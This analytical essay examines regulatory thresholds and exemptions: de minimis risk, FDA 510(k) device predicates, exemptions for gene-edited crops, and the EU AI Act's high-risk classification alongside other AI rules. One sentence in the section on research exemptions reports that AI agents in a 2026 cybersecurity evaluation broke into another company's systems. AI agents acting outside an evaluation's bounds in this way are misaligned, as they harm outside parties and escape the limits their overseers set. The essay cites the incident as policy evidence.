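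Mumpower (1986) argued that regulators should judge a threshold by the total risk that would accumulate from applying it over time, not by whether any single exemption looks reasonable. Suppose a chemical exempted under the packaging rule turns out to be a carcinogen posing a lifetime risk of exactly one in a million. Among about 260 million Americans in 1995, it would cause 260 cancers over a lifetime, or nearly four a year. If one exempted chemical in ten were like this, 100 exemptions would lead to about 37 cancers a year. These figures are pessimistic, because the FDA assumes the worst about exposure and many chemicals will be well below the limit, but its one-in-a-million calculation still covers only one chemical at a time.

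### Whether it is rational to ignore small risks

Philosophers disagree about whether any such threshold can be justified. According to Lundgren and Stefánsson's *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020), Martin Peterson examined several ways of setting one in 2002. He objected that any exact number is arbitrary, since nobody can explain why a risk of 1 in a million is negligible but a slightly larger one is not. Natural levels of risk are also a poor guide, because some natural hazards, such as radon gas, are serious.

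Another suggestion was to ignore risks whose effects nobody could detect. Peterson replied with an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If a substance raises the risk of a fatal disease from almost zero to 0.5%, doctors can identify the victims. If another raises it from 10% to 10.5%, it causes just as many deaths, but they can't be distinguished from normal variation. It would be strange to regulate only the first substance.

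Peterson concluded that the limit below which a risk is negligible is real but vague. A lifetime risk of one in a trillion is clearly negligible, even if people can't agree about one in a million. In any case, arbitrariness isn't a strong objection to a legal threshold. Speed limits are also arbitrary, but drivers still benefit from having a definite number.

Lundgren and Stefánsson's main objection is harder to answer, because it concerns who applies the threshold. Suppose an activity exposes each person to a one-in-a-million risk of death. In a town of 10,000 people, there is about a 1% chance that anyone dies, and the town council might reasonably ignore the risk. If 1,000 such towns do the same, ten deaths are expected, and at least one is almost certain. To avoid this, the regulator has to consider the whole population over time, including products not yet invented. But thresholds were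 meant to avoid such a large analysis, and ordinary officials can't carry it out anyway.

One objection to ignoring small risks completely uses the example of two playground paints that are identical except that one has a tiny chance of causing cancer in children with a rare condition. Someone who ignored that risk would have to call the paints equally good, although the safer one is obviously better. This objection doesn't apply to every legal threshold. The FDA, for example, can refuse to exempt a packaging chemical below 0.5 ppb if available information shows that it may endanger public health.

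Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, defends ignoring some very improbable risks. Smith notes that people drive to the shops without weighing the chance of killing someone on the way, and that someone who never ignores a tiny probability is easy to exploit. Suppose a stranger threatens to start a nuclear war unless such a person hands over their wallet. The stranger is almost certainly bluffing, but with billions of lives at stake, even a one-in-a-billion chance that the threat is real would be enough to make the person comply. Some object that nobody can say where the threshold belongs. Smith suggests treating it as an adjustable part of the theory, which our judgments about particular cases can help to set.

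But Smith also finds a serious flaw in thresholds based on probability. Suppose you ignore risks below 1 in 15,000, and drilling into a wall has a 1 in 20,000 chance of releasing blue asbestos and the same chance of releasing brown asbestos. You would ignore both risks if you listed them separately, but not if you listed them together as a 1 in 10,000 risk of releasing asbestos. Dividing one harm into several can put each part below the threshold, much as dividing a road into short sections can make the environmental effects of each section seem too small to matter.

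Smith's alternative is to ignore outcomes that are abnormal enough to need a special explanation, such as brake failure on a short drive. This avoids the asbestos problem, but it would be a poor rule for regulating technology, because nearly every serious industrial accident needs a special explanation, and the accidents that need the most explaining can be the worst.

Adler defends thresholds on more practical grounds. A fully rational official with unlimited time would not need them, but real officials have to save effort, and a threshold may save enough to justify the errors it causes. But nobody has worked out a general method for telling which thresholds do.

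Even without a general method, the cost of checking can settle some cases. The developer of a hormonal drug already knows it is a hormone, so checking costs almost nothing, and there is little excuse for relying on the 1 ppb threshold alone. For a packaging chemical, the most informative check is a two-year cancer study in animals, which can cost millions of dollars. That may be worthwhile for a chemical that comes close to 0.5 ppb in the average diet, but not for one that stays at a thousandth of that level.

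## Exemption because a product resembles an older one

The FDA based its packaging threshold on hundreds of chemicals that scientists had already tested. When a new product lacks a record of its own, a regulator can also rely on the record of a single older product that it judges similar enough.

Whether a product's resemblance to an older one justifies an exemption depends on which features they share. Tomatoes with identical DNA, grown in the same way, are equally safe to eat whatever method the breeder used. But a new artificial hip can have the same purpose and much the same shape as an older one and still shed more metal into the patient's body. In that case, the older hip's safety record is a poor guide to the new one's safety.

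### How the 510(k) route works

The FDA's premarket notification for medium-risk medical devices, known as 510(k) after a section of the food and drug statute, is a comparison of this kind. The older device, to which the new one must be "substantially equivalent", is the predicate. Maisel (2011), in *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process*, defines a predicate as a legally marketed device that does not require premarket approval, the FDA's full review. The process has four main steps:

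1. The company chooses one or more predicates.
2. The FDA checks that the new device has the same intended use as the predicate.
3. The FDA compares the technology. If the design or materials differ, the company must show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that its device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Laboratory tests are often enough.
4. If the FDA is satisfied, it clears the device, and other companies can then use that device as a predicate.

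A company that can't find a suitable predicate has to apply for premarket approval or, if the risk is low or moderate, for a "De Novo" classification, which creates a new device type.

The 510(k) route is a lighter review rather than a complete exemption. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen explain in *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (2011) that premarket approval, by contrast, requires clinical testing and inspections. The 2021 proposal described earlier would have removed even 510(k) review for 83 device types.

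When Congress created this system in 1976, it let devices already on the market serve as the first predicates, much as it let chemicals already on sale that year stay on the market. A chain of comparisons can therefore begin with a device that the FDA never assessed.

### The ancestry of a failed hip

DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, recalled its ASR XL hip implant in 2010. The company cited registry data from England and Wales showing that surgeons had to replace about 13% of these implants within five years. Both the ball and the cup were metal, and particles that wore off them could damage the surrounding tissue.

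In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) used FDA documents to trace the implant back through successive generations of predicates. They found 95 devices spanning more than five decades, including 52 versions of the cup. Ardaugh and colleagues wrote that many predicates in the 510(k) process have never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and that surgeons no longer use some of them because they performed poorly in patients.

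The ASR XL had a porous surface for bone to grow into, a metal ball that moved against a metal cup, and an unusually large ball diameter of 57 to 63 millimeters. No earlier implant had combined all three, and the balls were larger than those of the total hip replacements used as predicates. The FDA nevertheless judged equivalence by comparing selected features with those of earlier devices. This can work when features act separately, as the color and weight of a handle do. In a metal hip, however, the size of the ball affects how the metal surfaces wear, so evidence about each feature alone could not show how they would behave together.

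One failed implant doesn't show that this route to market is unsafe in general, or that full review would have blocked that implant. In a 2013 news release from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), Redberg acknowledged that even premarket approval does not always involve randomized trials.

### How small differences add up

Similarity does not carry over reliably from one end of a chain to the other. Suppose that the original device fails in a share $r_0$ of patients, and that reviewers accept each new device if its failure rate is at most a fraction $\delta$ higher than its predicate's. After $n$ generations, the failure rate could be as high as

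$$r_n = r_0 (1+\delta)^n.$$

If the original device fails in 2% of patients and each generation is 10% worse than the one before, the tenth successor fails in 5.2%. Probably nobody would notice any single step. A trial would need about 80,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 2% and 2.2%. Comparing the tenth successor with the original would take only about 530 in each group.

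This is a worst case, since manufacturers usually try to improve their products, and a chain of improvements is just as possible. But the calculation suggests an inexpensive safeguard, which is to compare new devices with both the latest model and a fixed reference that has a good clinical record.

Maisel's data on recalls are consistent with some drift. About 12% of recalls of 510(k) devices arose from a change to a specification, supplier or procedure that harmed the finished device. Companies can use a shorter "Special" submission when they modify their own products, and these submissions made up 34% of recalled clearances, compared with 22% of other clearances. Recalled devices also tended to have younger predicates, whose faults would have had less time to emerge. This doesn't prove that drift caused the recalls, because the kinds of device that companies modify most often may be riskier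 anyway.

### The missing denominator

Zuckerman and colleagues studied the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA put in its most serious category, for defects that could kill or seriously injure patients. Eighty of the devices had come through 510(k) and eight were exempt from premarket review, according to the National Center for Health Research's *Report Blames Speedy FDA Clearance for Medical Device Recalls*. Only 19%, or about 21, had premarket approval, according to the center's *Study on Medical Device Recalls Released*. The researchers argued that 12% of the recalled 510(k) devices should have had full review because their uses were risky or life-sustaining.

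It is tempting to conclude that 510(k) devices are more dangerous, but that requires knowing how many devices took each route. The study itself found that only about 1% of new device reviews used premarket approval. If the other 99% used 510(k), the rate of serious recalls per device was about 26 times higher for premarket approval:

$$\frac{21/1}{80/99} \approx 26.$$

The exact ratio is unreliable because the share of 510(k) devices is lower if the count includes exempt products. But 510(k) devices had the lower rate as long as they outnumbered approved devices by more than about four to one.

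This doesn't show that full review makes devices more dangerous, either, because the FDA reserves it for products such as heart valves, which can kill patients when they fail. To measure the effect of review, researchers would have to compare similar devices that took different routes, and recall counts don't provide that comparison.

Defenders of 510(k) can also point to the low number of recalls. Karen Riley, an FDA spokeswoman, replied to the study that 80 recalls were a small number and should be kept in perspective. By Maisel's figures, the FDA received at least 2,890 of these submissions a year, so there was at most about one serious recall for every 180 submissions over the same five years. Of the devices cleared from 2003 to 2009, 91.5% had no recall of any severity within six years of clearance.

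That is good evidence that the route works tolerably for most products, many of which are minor variations on familiar ones. A clinical trial for each would be expensive and reveal little. Still, recall counts treat a recall that affects ten patients the same as one that affects tens of thousands, and Maisel notes that companies may recall a product over a less than 1% chance of malfunction. A device that is harmless but useless may never be recalled.

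Comparing designs also cannot prevent all recalls, because a new device can match its predicate's design and still be poorly manufactured. Design problems accounted for 28% of recalls and manufacturing processes for 29%.

### AI devices with predicates that do something else

Of 691 AI medical devices cleared in the United States from 1995 to 2023, 97% came through the 510(k) route, according to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*.

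*The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* examined products for intensive care, including 24 that the FDA had cleared through 510(k). Most of these differed from their predicates in modest ways, such as using different patient data or leaving out children. But BriefCase, Critical Care Suite and Lung AI had predicates intended for different conditions, parts of the body and types of image.

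The AI devices cleared through 510(k) in 2024 had 141 different primary predicates, 50 of which were not AI products, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The predicates that companies reused were typically less than a year and a half old, so they had little track record to support clearing a new device.

One sensible reason to allow such comparisons is that similar products may pose similar risks. When any program that flags urgent hospital scans makes an error, either a missed patient waits too long or a false alarm wastes a doctor's time. Reviewers can therefore use an older program to decide which kinds of error to test for in a new one. But they can learn almost nothing from the older program about how often the new one makes those errors, because that depends on the new program's training data and the patients whose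 scans it processes.

Evidence for an AI device therefore has to come mostly from tests of that device. The FDA asks for such tests, as the many radiology submissions it put on hold suggest, but the public often can't see them. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found that only 53% of the 691 devices had a published summary that described a study, and that six devices had a randomized trial. Companies may have given the FDA more evidence than they published.

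Clearance also doesn't establish that two cleared programs agree. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of software that analyzes plaque in heart arteries, found weaker evidence that different companies' products agree than that each handles changes in scanner settings. A doctor who switches products could get a different result from the same scan, even though the FDA found each product equivalent to a predicate.

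### Foods from engineered plants

The argument from resemblance has a better record with genetically engineered crops. In 1992, two years before the first engineered whole food went on sale in the United States, the FDA announced that it would judge foods from new plant varieties by their characteristics, whatever method the breeder had used. It presumed that a protein added to a plant was safe if it closely resembled proteins already common in food. Developers were to consult the agency if, for example, the new variety had more of a natural toxin, fewer nutrients, or a protein from a food that causes allergies.

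A new food can resemble an older one but differ in a feature that makes it harmful. In the 1990s the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred developed a soybean with a Brazil nut protein to improve its value as animal feed. The soybean looked much like any other, but scientists tested the protein on blood from people with Brazil nut allergies and found that it would probably cause a reaction. Pioneer abandoned the product. A comparison of the soybean's general appearance and composition could have missed the problem.

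Consultation was voluntary in 1992 and still is. The FDA reaffirmed the arrangement in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA’s Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026).

*Genetically Engineered Crops*, a 2016 report by a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, reviewed two decades of experience and found no substantiated evidence that the engineered foods then on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Among other evidence, the committee compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten these foods since the 1990s, with trends in Britain and western Europe, where people had eaten very little of them. It found no differences that suggested the foods were causing disease.

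The committee knew that national disease trends would miss a small effect, but it also had animal feeding studies and chemical analyses of the foods. This record is much stronger than an absence of complaints. Its main weakness as an argument for exempting new crops is its narrow range, since most of the engineered crops that farmers had grown resisted insects, tolerated herbicides, or both.

The committee did find one serious farming problem. Where farmers relied heavily on a single herbicide, weeds evolved resistance to it. A soybean that tolerates the herbicide can be as good to eat as its parent and still change how much herbicide farmers spray, so its similarity as food is no evidence that growing it will have the same effects.

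### The American exemptions for edited plants

Newer tools such as CRISPR can change a plant's DNA at a chosen place without adding genes from an unrelated species. In 2020 the US Department of Agriculture exempted plants with certain changes that conventional breeding could also achieve. The Genetic Literacy Project, which generally favors agricultural biotechnology, lists the exempt changes as a single change that results when the cell repairs a targeted break, the replacement of one DNA letter, and the addition of a gene from the plant's natural gene pool.

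Developers could decide for themselves whether a plant qualified. The department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) offered to confirm their conclusion, but they did not have to ask. The Center for Science in the Public Interest complained that most engineered and edited plants would now escape any oversight.

APHIS added further exemptions in November 2024. On December 2, a federal court in California vacated the whole 2020 rule, partly because APHIS had not addressed a 2002 National Academy of Sciences study that conflicted with its reasoning about conventional breeding, according to Hogan Lovells. The court left in place the exemptions that at least 99 plants had already received, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond.

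The ruling brought back the earlier regulations, which cover an engineered plant if it contains DNA from a plant pest, such as a bacterium that causes plant disease, or if APHIS has reason to think the plant is itself a pest. Developers can ask APHIS whether their plant is covered, and an edited plant with no pest DNA may not be reviewed at all. The 2020 rule at least based its exemptions on the change to the plant. The older test is stranger, because a plant can be harmless with a fragment of pest DNA or troublesome without any.

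Developers can petition APHIS to release a regulated plant from regulation, and APHIS then compares the plant with its unmodified parent. For example, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 APHIS invited comments on a Pioneer corn engineered to resist caterpillars, after a draft assessment found it unlikely to pose a greater plant pest risk than the unmodified corn. The unmodified parent is a fixed reference, which the hip's reviewers lacked. If every engineered corn has to match ordinary corn, small differences can't build up from one engineered variety to the next.

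The comparison covers only the risk of harm to other plants. APHIS used to study wider environmental effects under NEPA too, but now considers that unnecessary. If a plant is not a pest, the law requires APHIS to release it, and NEPA does not require a study when an agency has no discretion.

The department again wants broader exemptions. In a request for comments in the Federal Register (2026), it stated that decades of evaluating engineered plants had not revealed a distinct set of risks. This is real evidence, though it comes from plants that officials reviewed. A planned rule would exempt products that the department has already reviewed and released, and APHIS has explained that a release would then also cover later insertions that produce the same product. Exempt products would thus be only a few steps removed from a reviewed one, leaving little room for differences to accumulate. Bergeson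 and Hutton (2026) report in *USDA’s 2026 Unified Agenda Includes Biobased Product and Biotechnology Rulemakings* that the department had intended to propose the rule in July but had published nothing by August 3.

### The EU's category 1 plants

The European Union has tried to define resemblance with numbers. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), an edited plant belongs to category 1, and escapes the EU's rules on genetically modified organisms, if it could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. The regulation tests this as follows:

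- **Targeted edits:** Each may replace or insert up to 20 nucleotides (DNA letters) or delete any number, with at most three edits in any protein-coding sequence.
- **Added genes:** Breeders may insert or substitute continuous stretches of DNA from the gene pool available to conventional breeders. They may not interrupt one of the plant's own genes, unless the resulting combination already occurs in that pool.
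- **Total:** The plant may have at most 20 changes for each single set of chromosomes. That allows 40 in a plant with two sets and 120 in bread wheat, which has six.

Plants meant to tolerate herbicides or make a known insecticide cannot be in category 1. Unlike American developers under the 2020 rule, European developers cannot decide for themselves whether a plant qualifies, because authorities must verify that it meets the criteria before its release.

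Environmental groups call the new rules a backdoor deregulation, according to AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026). The French food safety agency, ANSES, raised a more specific scientific objection to an earlier draft in 2023, arguing that the number of changed DNA letters doesn't measure risk. Changing one letter can make a plant tolerate a herbicide, while deleting thousands may have no noticeable effect. The European Food Safety Authority replied in 2024 that changes of these kinds and numbers also occur in plants through natural mutation and conventional breeding, so the risks should be similar.

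Both agencies have a point. The criteria test whether conventional breeding could have produced the plant, and they do this fairly well for individual changes but less well for combinations. If a particular mutation occurs in one plant in 100 million, two such mutations occur together by chance in one plant in 10 quadrillion. Breeders can combine mutations by crossing plants, but combining 20 could take many years, and an edited plant may have no existing counterpart whose track record could stand in for its own. Even so, a cap on the total number of changes limits how much a plant can differ from its conventional relatives, and the 510(k) route has no comparable limit.

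The equivalence argument also depends on conventional breeding being safe enough to serve as a standard. It mostly is, but an edited plant can be equivalent to a conventionally bred one that is unsafe. In 1970, American breeders withdrew the Lenape, a conventionally bred potato, because it contained too much of a natural toxin.

The exclusion of herbicide-tolerant crops from category 1 also draws criticism from the other side. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) lists the category 1 exclusions among the reform's limitations. According to the regulation, herbicide-tolerant crops can encourage resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique". By that reasoning, a conventionally bred crop with the same trait deserves the same scrutiny. But the exclusion does address a harm that comes from how farmers use the plant, which regulators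 could not detect by counting DNA changes.

The new rules entered into force on July 16, 2026, but will apply only from July 17, 2028, according to the European Commission. Until then, edited plants remain subject to the EU's existing rules on genetically modified organisms.

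## Low-risk tiers in AI laws

The EU exempts a gene-edited plant from its rules on genetically modified organisms only after an authority has verified that the plant meets the criteria. The EU is less strict with software. Under its AI Act of 2024, the company that develops an AI system usually decides for itself whether the system is risky enough for the Act's main duties to apply, and for most systems nobody has to make that decision.

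The EU's AI Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. High-risk AI systems are the next tier down. Their providers, usually the companies that develop them, must manage the risks, use suitable training data, document how the system works and make sure people can oversee it. Some other systems are subject only to transparency rules. A chatbot's provider, for example, must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. The Act imposes almost no duties on providers of the rest. According to the European Commission's explanatory web page, *AI Act*, most AI systems "pose limited to no risk".

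### Exempt unless listed

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the law requires an outside body to assess that product. Or its intended purpose can appear on a list of uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, policing and border control. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive, so an unlisted use doesn't count, even if it belongs to one of the eight areas.

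Everything else is exempt by default. This takes less justification than an American categorical exclusion, which requires a finding about the exempt class. European lawmakers found that the listed uses pose a significant risk, but they made no finding about the uses they left out. They may have judged some of those harmless and never thought of others. Like the FCC's 1986 exclusion, the default also covers whatever engineers invent later. A new use stays in the lowest tier unless the Commission adds it to the list.

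The intended purpose is whatever the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Two programs that do nearly the same thing can therefore be in different tiers. In the Commission's examples, a program that an employment agency uses to suggest vacancies to jobseekers is high-risk, but one that a jobseeker uses to rank vacancies is not. This distinction makes some sense, because a jobseeker can stop using a bad program, while an agency's clients may not know which program it uses. But a program that rarely shows women the better-paid jobs could do much the same harm in either case.

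General-purpose assistants are harder to classify because people can use them for almost anything. (The models underneath them have separate rules, based partly on training compute.) The European Commission proposes to treat such a system as high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude the listed uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the company's advertising promoted them. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, warns that this requirement may be hard to meet, since many providers advertise their assistants for recruitment or legal research. The draft reverses the default for these products, because the provider has to act to keep them out of the high-risk tier. An employer that turns an ordinary chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants can also take on the provider's duties.

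### How many systems the list covers

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, its impact assessment put the high-risk share at 5 to 15% of all AI applications. The figure, which helped officials estimate what the law would cost, was a guess at how many systems the high-risk list would cover. It didn't measure how often other systems hurt people, so it is no evidence that the remaining 85 to 95% are harmless. Many of them surely are, and some, such as spam filters and video game opponents, don't need to be studied.

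The guess may also have been too low. In 2023 the appliedAI Initiative, a German organization that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 AI systems used in business. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, and it could not classify the other 40%, so the high-risk share of the sample was between 18% and 58%. Many of the unclear cases concerned critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement or product safety.

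The sample was not random and left out most consumer software, so it cannot show what share of all AI systems is high-risk. The law was also still a draft, and lawmakers had not settled the exemptions described below. But the unclear cases are a problem however common high-risk systems are. If people who had studied the draft could not classify two systems in five, a company will often be unsure about its own product too, and choosing the lower tier would save it money.

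### The four conditions in Article 6(3)

A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk tier under Article 6(3) of the Act, which the Commission calls the filter. The filter applies only to listed uses, not to regulated products. The system must meet at least one of four conditions, shown here with examples adapted from the draft guidelines.

| Condition | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
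|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labeling documents "useful" or "less useful" for the person who decides |
| It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review | Checking completed benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
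| It prepares for an assessment | Showing a benefits official the relevant law | Recommending a decision on the applicant's case |

The reasoning behind all four is that such a system doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision, so it can't do much harm. Like the inventory argument for small reactors, this argument puts a bound on the possible harm without needing a track record, which is an advantage for a new product.

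Engineers can calculate what is in a reactor, but the limit is less firm for software because a program's influence depends on who uses it and what happens when it is wrong. One of the Commission's examples of a narrow procedural task is a program that detects incomplete forms so officials can return them to applicants. If it wrongly flags a complete visa application, the applicant may lose weeks or miss a deadline, even though the program plays no part in deciding who gets a visa.

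Nobody has to look for such effects. The European Commission says there is no separate assessment of whether the system poses a significant risk. If the system meets one of the conditions, the provider may treat it as posing no significant risk, even though some risks might remain. To compensate, the Commission holds that the conditions "must be interpreted narrowly", because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

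A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or likely performance at work. For example, a program that compares recruiters' decisions with past patterns could meet the third condition, but it loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, because that is profiling. Merely grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it involves no prediction or judgment.

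The draft also addresses segmentation in software. A company might sell one module that extracts facts from job applications, another that compares those facts with the job description, and a third that sorts the results. If their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals, the Commission would classify the combination as one high-risk system, even if some modules would be exempt on their own. The draft applies the same rule to AI agents that work together.

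A provider that claims the exemption must write an assessment before it sells the system or puts it into use. Under the draft, the assessment must describe the system's intended purpose and explain why the system is on the list of uses, which condition it meets and why it does not profile anyone. The provider does not need an official to approve the exemption first, but it must register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to the authorities on request.

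National authorities can investigate afterward, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid those rules. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones.

### A hiring tool in three versions

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs. The list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, in particular analyzing and filtering job applications, so the software is high-risk by default and the company needs an exemption to avoid that classification.

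The basic version copies each applicant's degrees, skills and past jobs into a database that recruiters can search. The Commission lists this among its examples of exempt systems. (The draft calls it a narrow procedural task but mistakenly cites the clause on preparatory tasks, which the final version may correct.) The software handles personal data but doesn't evaluate anyone, so this isn't profiling. Once the company has written its assessment and registered the software, it can start selling it.

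The second version also scores each applicant's fit for the job and lists the top five. It does not qualify for the exemption because it no longer performs a narrow or preparatory task, as it evaluates people and influences who gets an interview, and it does not improve or check a decision that a person has already made. It also profiles applicants by using personal data to predict how they will perform, which would rule out the exemption on its own.

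In the third version, a recruiter has to review every score and can overrule it. The Commission says a provider cannot exempt a system simply by requiring human review, because that does not change what the software is for. This is sensible, since a recruiter with 500 applications may look closely only at the highest-scoring ones. Human oversight is also one of the duties for high-risk systems, so it would be odd if it exempted a system from those duties.

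The distinction between the first two versions is clearer on paper than in practice. The Commission treats a tool as high-risk if it searches CVs for criteria chosen by a recruiter, such as years of experience, and produces a shortlist. A recruiter who types the same criteria into the exempt database also gets a shortlist. If the software misreads the dates on an unusual CV, both shortlists omit the applicant. The Act would require the company to test the accuracy of the high-risk tool but not of the database. Laws on discrimination and data protection still apply to both.

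A company could not yet rely fully on this analysis. The guidelines were legally due by February 2, 2026, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. Officials did not publish the draft until May 19. They later extended the consultation to July 23 and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*. No final version appears to have come out by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

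### What the EU changed in 2026

In July 2026, before most of the AI Act's high-risk rules had taken effect, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for listed uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for regulated products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The rules were impractical to apply on time because the technical standards for companies were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise them. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that has since been updated.

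The postponement also lets more systems avoid the high-risk duties, because the Act largely exempts those already on the market when the duties begin. A company that first sells its CV-scoring software in November 2027 can keep selling the same version to private employers without meeting the duties. It loses this exemption if it significantly changes the design, which most software companies will eventually want to do. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

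The amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, performance or quality control does not qualify as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that saves electricity in an elevator would normally be exempt, unless a fault in it could make the elevator move with the doors open. This exception keeps the narrower definition from being a large loophole, although the manufacturer is the first to judge what a fault could do.

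In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that providers who classify their own systems as exempt should no longer have to register them. The EU's data protection authorities objected that this would reduce accountability and tempt companies to claim the exemption when their systems don't qualify. Parliament and the member states simplified the registration requirement but kept it, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

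Providers still have to give the system's name and purpose and the condition they rely on. They no longer have to publish a short summary of their reasons or list the countries where the system is available. The summary can't have taken much extra work, because the provider has to write a full assessment anyway. It was also the most useful entry for outsiders. Without it, a rejected applicant can look up a hiring tool and learn that its maker says it performs a preparatory task, but not why. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

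### Research and testing before release

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market or into use. It also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. These exemptions make sense because most of the evidence about a new system comes from testing it, so a law that required the evidence before the tests would be impossible to obey. A hiring program that ranks invented applicants in a laboratory also can't keep anyone from getting a job.

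This reasoning depends on a test having no effects outside it. That is usually the case, but in July 2026 AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into another company's systems, as the independent evaluator METR described in August. The more a system can do on its own, the less a regulator can infer from its release date about when it could first cause harm.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A provider that wants to try a high-risk system on real people before release needs a testing plan, an authority's approval and the participants' informed consent, though consent is not required for some police work. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the provider can normally go ahead, even if the authority simply lacked the staff to review the plan. The 2026 amendments extended these tests from listed uses to many regulated products. Such tests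 let a company gather evidence about a new technology while few people are exposed to it, much like the demonstration projects that American environmental officials once recommended.

### American and Canadian designs

Other governments also sort AI by use, but they differ in who must justify an exemption. The White House budget office's memo M-25-21, issued in April 2025, covers federal agencies' own use of AI. It requires extra safeguards, such as testing before deployment and an impact assessment, for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The memo lists uses that count as high-impact unless agency officials determine that a particular use does not meet the definition.

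The official therefore judges the system's effects, whereas Article 6(3) describes four types of task instead. The official also knows how the agency will use the system, which a software company often does not know. But agencies are not neutral either, because the people who decide may work for the office that wants the tool.

Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, was closer to the European design. A system was high-risk if it was a substantial factor in a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan or housing. The law used nearly the same words as the EU's to exclude systems that performed narrow procedural tasks or detected patterns in past decisions. But it did not require companies to register the systems they excluded, so outsiders had no list to check. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect.

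Canada's federal government does not let a department skip the first look. Before using software to make or support an administrative decision about a person or business, officials generally have to complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire of about a hundred questions on the decision, the data and the people affected. The answers produce a score, which places the system at one of four impact levels:

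- **Level I:** up to 25% of the maximum score
- **Level II:** 26 to 50%
- **Level III:** 51 to 75%
- **Level IV:** 76 to 100%

Safeguards increase with the level. A person has to make the final decision at the two highest levels, for instance. Even a Level I system has a completed assessment, which the department is supposed to publish, so there is at least some record of why officials thought the effects were small.

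The weights in the questionnaire are still a matter of judgment, and the officials who fill it in want to use the system being assessed. A department that reports strong precautions has its score reduced by 15%, which can move a system from Level III to Level II. The reduction makes sense if the precautions work, but it depends on what officials report, not on results. The questionnaire would also be harder to impose on private companies, which release far more software than a government.

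### Self-classification in New York City

The EU's high-risk rules do not yet apply, so nobody knows how honestly or accurately companies will use Article 6(3). The best available evidence comes from Local Law 144, a New York City law on hiring tools that the city began enforcing in July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

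The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and the city interpreted this narrowly. A tool that scores applicants is covered if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule people's conclusions. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can conclude that the law doesn't apply. Employers make this decision themselves and don't have to tell anyone.

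Lucas Wright and colleagues tested the law in *Null Compliance* (2024). They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports for 18 employers and notices to candidates for 13, less than 5% in each case.

Some of the 95% may not have used automated tools, and others may have concluded in good faith that their tools were not covered, so the figure doesn't show that all of these employers were breaking the law. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't distinguish these employers from ones that ignored the law. As with the FDA's reports of harm from medical devices, the count was low and nobody knew what it should have been.

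A later audit by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, came closer to measuring violations. The city agency responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Few complaints are to be expected, because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know exists. Most of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line also failed to reach the right office.

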